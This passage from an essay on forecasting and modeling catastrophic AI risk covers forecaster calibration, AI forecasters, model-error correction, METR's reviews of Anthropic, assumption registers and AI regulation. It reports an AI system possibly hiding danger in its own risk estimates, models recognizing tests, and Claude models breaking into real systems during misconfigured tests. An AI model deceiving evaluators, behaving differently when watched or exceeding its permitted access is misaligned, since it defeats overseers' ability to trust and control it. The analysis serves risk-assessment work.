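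Conditional questions can also make a forecast useful sooner. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI systems gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but tests soon indicated that an existing system already had. The experts' mistake about timing doesn't show whether their 1.5 percent estimate is accurate, but anyone who trusts that estimate should now use it instead of 0.3 percent.

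### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions and have become very good at ordinary forecasting. The platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equal performance.

| Period | Bots' score relative to professionals |
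|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from significant, but that doesn't prove the teams were equal. The 95 percent interval for the late 2024 comparison extended about ten points either way, wide enough for either team to be well ahead. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. Still, the improvement since 2025 is too large to dismiss. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he doubted a year earlier that AI forecasters were close to human performance but now thinks they are, though he works with a company that builds them.

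These results are convincing partly because the bots answered before anyone knew the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* questions earlier claims of parity that relied on backtests, because information about the outcome can leak into a backtest. An AI system asked to "predict" last year's election may have been trained on the result, or may find it in a web search.

Success on ordinary questions may not extend to the ones risk modelers ask. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. Causal questions are even harder. For example, companies may adopt a safeguard because they already face more attacks, so attacks could be more common where the safeguard is in place even if it works.

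The institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test AI systems on causal questions. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it many times to see how the outcomes differ. They can then ask an AI system to predict the effect and check its answer. As with climate scientists' perfect-model tests, a pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because a game has fixed rules and leaves out most of politics.

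Alexander also reports that top human and AI forecasters underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI forecasters are therefore weak on the subject where AI risk analysts most want their help.

### Asking AI systems about AI risk

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard on which AI systems estimate catastrophic risks. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median of four systems' forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of humanity: 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. LEAP's experts had given 0.3, 2 and 5 percent on a similar question. For 2050 and 2100, the AI systems' overall estimates are higher than what the experts estimated assuming rapid progress.

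Individual systems' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The four estimates behind the median are less independent than four separate opinions would be. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each system searches the web and reads sources before answering, so it may find LEAP's results or another published estimate. A researcher could test for this by blocking those pages and measuring how much the forecasts change. The institute presents the method as a supplement to human judgment, which seems right.

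A special difficulty is that these systems are estimating the danger from systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues call this epistemic circularity and warn that more capable systems may give answers that are biased or strategic. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system would hide the danger it poses and always report a low risk, while an honest system would report a low risk half the time. After a low report, the chance that the system is hiding something rises to

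0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%

A reassuring estimate is therefore worth little unless other evidence shows that the system is honest. A high estimate can also be unreliable, because AI systems are trained on many texts about AI disasters and may be repeating them.

The circularity is less serious for narrow questions whose answers can be checked against outside data. If an AI system estimates how often ransomware groups succeed, investigators can compare its estimate with police data. They can also use several developers' systems and check whether a system rates its own developer's products as safer than independent evaluators do. No such comparison is available for the total risk of catastrophe, and an AI system's good record of forecasting elections doesn't replace one.

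### When does skill carry over?

Skill on seed questions should carry over best when the target requires the same knowledge and kind of reasoning. The ice-sheet study comes fairly close to meeting this condition. In the tournament, superforecasters, who had earned their reputation largely on political and economic events, made large errors about AI benchmarks only three years ahead. Specialists did better on AI progress, but that result, like Kokotajlo's record, is weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of AI.

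An expert can be well calibrated at 10 or 90 percent but still not know whether a remote risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. Ordinary scoring hardly penalizes such errors. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 1 percent when the true chance is one in a million usually loses only 0.0001 points, so a forecaster could overstate rare risks 10,000-fold and still rank near the top of a leaderboard.

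Organizers can test this directly with a large set of unlikely events. Suppose one forecaster gives each event a 0.38 percent chance and another gives each 3 percent, as the two groups did for extinction. If the true rate is 3 percent, it takes about 64 independent events on average for the evidence to favor the second forecaster by 10 to 1. If the true rate is 0.38 percent, it takes about 123 to favor the first by as much. A test of that size is feasible, and the events could include laboratory accidents, failures of large computer networks and sudden jumps in AI capability. The results would show who tends to exaggerate small risks and who tends to dismiss them, but not who understands extinction, because experience with rare accidents may be little help with an unprecedented event.

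### Are extinction probabilities fit for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this gap cannot be closed. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they distinguish three ways to support a probability. The first is to count similar cases, as insurers do, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do for an asteroid's path, but no comparable theory covers AI. The third is subjective judgment, and they see no evidence that anyone's judgment about such an event is skillful. They argue that expressing a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement, and they object to governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of such numbers. They favor policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates.

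Defenders of explicit numbers reply that the decision still has to be made, even if no one gives a number. In *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), Alexander argues that probabilities for one-off events express a judgment clearly and that some people are demonstrably good at giving them. Words hide disagreement, because two officials can both call a risk "small" when one means 5 percent and the other means one in a million. Words also make predictions harder to test. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction that AI will raise cybercrime "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a prediction that damage will rise tenfold.

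Both sides have a point, but they are partly defending different uses of numerical estimates. The case for numbers is strong when people use them to find where they disagree, or to estimate the chance of steps that someone will eventually observe. It is much weaker for a single probability of extinction, where the best available test found no link between forecasters' accuracy and their beliefs about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a figure shouldn't settle whether to ban a technology, but that doesn't mean policymakers should treat the risk as zero, which would be an equally unsupported estimate.

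A policymaker can often avoid choosing between the estimates by working out how high the risk must be to justify a measure. If a cheap reporting rule is justified at any extinction risk above 0.1 percent, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the AI experts' 3 percent both support it. If a long pause in development is justified only above 1 percent, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions. An official who then chooses the pause should explain, without citing the experts' forecasting record, why their figure deserves more trust.

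## Allowing for model error, independent review and monitoring

A risk model may give a very low probability of catastrophe because the risk is low or because the reasoning contains a mistake. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include both possibilities in one number. They point out that a model gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the condition that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

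P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model puts a risk at one in a million. There is a 1 percent chance that the model is flawed, and in that case the risk is one in 1,000. The combined risk is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possible flaw, so refining the model until it gives one in a billion would lower the total only to ten in a million. Checking the argument for mistakes would be a much better use of the analysts' time.

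The table shows the combined risk, in chances per million, for other assumptions about the flaw.

| Chance of a flaw | Risk of 1 in 100,000 if flawed | Risk of 1 in 1,000 if flawed | Risk of 1 in 100 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 11 | 101 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 101 | 1,001 |

Because nobody knows which cell is right, an analyst should report the total along with the model's own figure and both assumptions, so that readers can substitute their own.

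Allowing for model error raises a risk estimate of one in a million because, although the true risk could be lower, almost all other possible values are higher. For larger estimates, the effect is smaller and can go either way. If a model gives 10 percent and has a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the combined risk is between 9.9 and 10.9 percent, whatever the risk is in the flawed case. The correction therefore matters most when a developer claims that a catastrophic risk is negligible.

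### Where could the 1 percent come from?

No one has reliable statistics on mistakes in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work.

| Type of work | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 0.006% retracted; an estimated 0.1 to 1% if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones |
| Doses of medicine in hospitals | 1 to 2% wrong |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | About 11% flawed |
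| Spreadsheets in everyday use | About 88% with errors |

These rates measure different things. Most of the flawed statistical results came from rounding or copying mistakes, while a retraction usually means that the main finding can't be trusted. An analyst who counts every small slip as a flaw should use a high chance of a flaw but a low risk given a flaw, because most slips hardly change the answer. Combining the spreadsheet error rate with the risk from a fatal mistake would greatly exaggerate the total risk.

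Longer arguments are also more likely to contain an error. One safety analysis of a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a 0.01 percent chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk. A model with 50 inputs, each with a 1 percent chance of a mistake, has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one mistake.

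Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures among theory, model and calculation:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test made a modeling error. They understood the physics but left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. Nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.

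For an AI risk model, an analyst might put these probabilities at 95, 80 and 98 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance of a flaw. The numbers are judgments, but writing them separately shows where more checking would help. A second programmer can find a calculation error but probably won't find a route to catastrophe that the model omits.

A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. After the New York collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that its safety case treated the Earth's survival as evidence without considering that only survivors could observe it. Their own analysis set a tighter upper limit on the risk, less than one in a trillion per year. If Thomas is right about what survivors can infer, the omission may not have been a flaw.

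### Several arguments instead of one

Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the risk from model error. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 analysis by the physicists Giddings and Mangano of whether the Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Giddings and Mangano first argued that any such black hole would quickly decay. If it didn't, known physics suggested that it would keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, either the black hole would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

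If each of three arguments has a 10 percent chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that all three are flawed is 0.1 percent. A 2 percent chance of a mistake common to all three raises that to about 2.1 percent.

Even several good arguments can't support extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that a careful physicist has made a mistake is vastly larger.

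The formula also gives a test for safety claims, since the total risk can't be lower than its second term. Suppose a regulator's limit is 0.1 percent a year and a developer's safety argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed. The developer has to show that the risk would be below 1 percent a year even if the argument were flawed. Ord and colleagues applied this test to the Large Hadron Collider with an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low.

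### Choices that work under several models

Suppose the chance that a new AI system causes a trillion-dollar disaster is 0.01, 0.5 or 5 percent, depending on which of three risk models is used. Restricting access to vetted customers costs $2 billion in lost business and removes 80 percent of the risk. Delaying release for a year costs $10 billion and removes 90 percent. The table shows the cost of each choice plus the expected damage under that choice.

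| Total expected cost | 0.01% model | 0.5% model | 5% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | $0.1 billion | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Restrict access | $2 billion | $3 billion | $12 billion |
| Delay for a year | $10 billion | $10.5 billion | $15 billion |

Restricting access is best under two of the three models and costs only about $1.9 billion more than the best choice under the third, so the developer can choose it without knowing which model is right. But all three calculations assume that restrictions remove 80 percent of the risk. Under the 5 percent model, delay becomes the better choice if restrictions remove less than 74 percent, so the developer should investigate the 80 percent figure before trying to improve the probabilities.

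Another approach is to leave a margin for error by acting before the estimate reaches the threshold. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards once AI doubles the speed of its research, and its estimate of the current speedup has a standard error of 0.3. If it waits until the estimate reaches 2, there is about an even chance that the true speedup has already passed 2. Acting at an estimate of 1.5 reduces that chance to about 5 percent.

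Some industries also impose requirements that don't depend on a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine risk estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They think AI needs both, but developers can't yet prove much about how an AI system will behave. Guarantees are easier to provide for the surrounding equipment, such as a test computer with no physical connection to the internet.

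### The cost of too much caution

Precautions can also do harm. Suppose an AI system would save 10,000 lives in its first year by improving medical diagnosis, but releasing it has a small chance of killing all 8 billion people. If that chance is one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, so delaying release by a year would lose more lives than it saves. If the chance is eleven in a million, the expected number is 88,000, and delay could save far more lives than it loses. But if the delay removed only a tenth of that risk, it would save about 8,800 lives on average, fewer than the 10,000 lost by waiting. Giving weight to future generations would strengthen the case for delay, but the case would still depend on how much the delay reduced the risk.

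Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel. This reply works for the pencil but is less helpful when people disagree about whether a mechanism is plausible. The Large Hadron Collider, which led to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, might still not be running if physicists had first needed to agree on the chance of disaster given a flaw in their safety argument.

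Analysts can also be too cautious without realizing it. If they triple each of five factors to be safe and the model multiplies them, the result is 243 times too high. It is better to use a realistic estimate for each factor and add one visible margin to the result.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

People are bad at finding mistakes in their own arguments, so Ord and colleagues recommend independent replication and a "red team" that tries to prove the assessment wrong. In AI, the most detailed public examples of independent challenge are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

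Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an assessment of the risk of misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Its argument consisted of eight claims, including that the company's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic had considered enough kinds of threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by an outside reader, notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

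On October 20, METR's reviewers gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

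As with the black holes, there could be three arguments for safety: the AI system can't cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, and it wouldn't try. METR based its rating mostly on the first, which becomes weaker as systems become more capable, so a reader can't assume that the rating still applies to later systems.

Agreement from reviewers who might not notice a high risk is also fairly weak evidence that a "low" rating is right. Suppose they would agree with the rating 95 percent of the time when it was right and 60 percent when it was wrong. Their agreement would lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the rating is wrong from 20 percent to about 14 percent.

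Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the underlying data. They thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that appeared only in the internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. Its comments on the draft led to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

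In March, METR (2026) had already warned that Claude Opus 4.6 might recognize when it was being tested, which would weaken the evidence that it behaves well. In May, METR (2026) had also found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

METR's next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on much more information, including extensive internal data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which gave readers little idea how close the figure was to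 2. Anthropic's private report called a factor above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

### Who can check the reviewers?

Greater access can make a review better informed but harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion to the November review, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep useful secrets from other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but readers have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see.

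*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and METR itself acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator. But METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic's reasoning, so its reviews provide more scrutiny than the company's own assessment would.

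Anthropic has since expanded the arrangement. The Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reports that from October 15 six METR staff received nearly the same access as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. This addresses part of Gyges's criticism, but Anthropic still decides whether the arrangement continues.

A regulator could test reviewers by planting errors in a copy of a risk report. If the reviewers found 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 real ones, a rough estimate would be 20 real errors, with 8 still undiscovered. The true number could be higher, because planted errors may be easier to find. Two review teams that didn't share an office or a funder would provide a further check.

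### An assumption register

A risk model's assumptions can fail after the model has been reviewed. Jackson and colleagues list tracking assumptions as an open problem in AI risk modeling. A simple method is to keep a register that lists, for each assumption, the evidence for it, the person responsible for it, and an event that would require a new review.

Some of Anthropic's own tests show why independent review and monitoring are needed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four tests in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It discovered the fourth in August, after it gathered transcripts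 for METR and came across a set that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

The register below is for a model of the risk that an AI system causes serious harm while its developer uses it internally. The entries are illustrative.

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Event that triggers review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test computers can't reach the internet | An attempt to connect fails before every test | Head of security | Any outside connection, or a new test supplier |
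| The system can't complete a long attack alone | Repeated runs on a cyber range | Head of evaluations | It completes over half the steps, or a new training method comes into use |
| It behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Matched tasks that look like tests and like ordinary work | Head of alignment research | It mentions being tested noticeably more often |
| Monitors catch 90 percent of harmful actions | Staff plant harmful actions and count how many the monitors flag | Head of monitoring | A missed incident, an outage, or a catch rate below 90 percent |
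| No important route to harm is missing | Two teams' lists of routes, made separately | Lead risk modeler | An incident that fits no route on the lists |

The evidence for each assumption should be strong enough to support it. For example, monitors would have to catch 29 planted actions in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that their catch rate is at least 90 percent. The register should also record how the estimate changes if an assumption fails. For example, if monitors catch only 50 percent of harmful actions instead of 90 percent, five times as many get through.

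Owners need the authority to act, because an evaluation lead who finds that an assumption has failed but can't pause a release can only report the problem. It also helps if someone else decides whether the trigger has occurred, because an owner under pressure to meet a deadline may be tempted to explain it away.

### Reviews by date and by event

Companies often review risk models on fixed dates. If AI systems' time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold between yearly reviews and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones. Even a thorough review can soon be out of date. METR's November verdict, for example, covered models as of July 15, almost four months earlier.

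Reviews triggered by events can respond faster. Within about a month of disclosing the first three break-ins, Anthropic described changes to its security and training in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. One event had therefore cast doubt on several assumptions, and a review limited to the faulty internet connection would have missed most of them.

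However, an event can't trigger a review if nobody notices it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company discovered that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests, had left a gap in its protection against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. A quarterly test of every safeguard would have had a good chance of finding the gap within three months. Developers need scheduled reviews as well as those triggered by events, because scheduled reviews can catch failures that no alarm detects.

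The release of a new model is an obvious trigger for an assessment, but developers may use a model internally long before they release it. METR (2026) argued in a June progress report that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than one assessment per release. It had already tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month.

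A sensible schedule would combine a monthly check of the register, a full review every quarter, and an immediate review after a trigger. The monthly check can be short if nothing has changed. Without the monthly check, a model can keep producing precise numbers from assumptions that no longer hold, as the unchanged mortgage model did before 2008.

### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice asks for "state of the art" risk modeling, which it does not define, and expects independent evaluators to test the most advanced AI models, with some exceptions. According to The Next Web (2026), the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

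California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) says the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

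The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but has earlier deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

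None of these requirements specifies which tests a risk model has to pass, how large an error is acceptable, or how to allow for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had fully followed its published framework without learning whether its risk estimates were reliable.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that discussion of auditing has gone further than the science supports. Companies don't yet make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could verify or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Regulators could start standardizing claims before such a method exists by requiring each risk estimate to come with its main assumptions, the developer's estimate of the chance of model error, and dated predictions that an auditor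 can later score.
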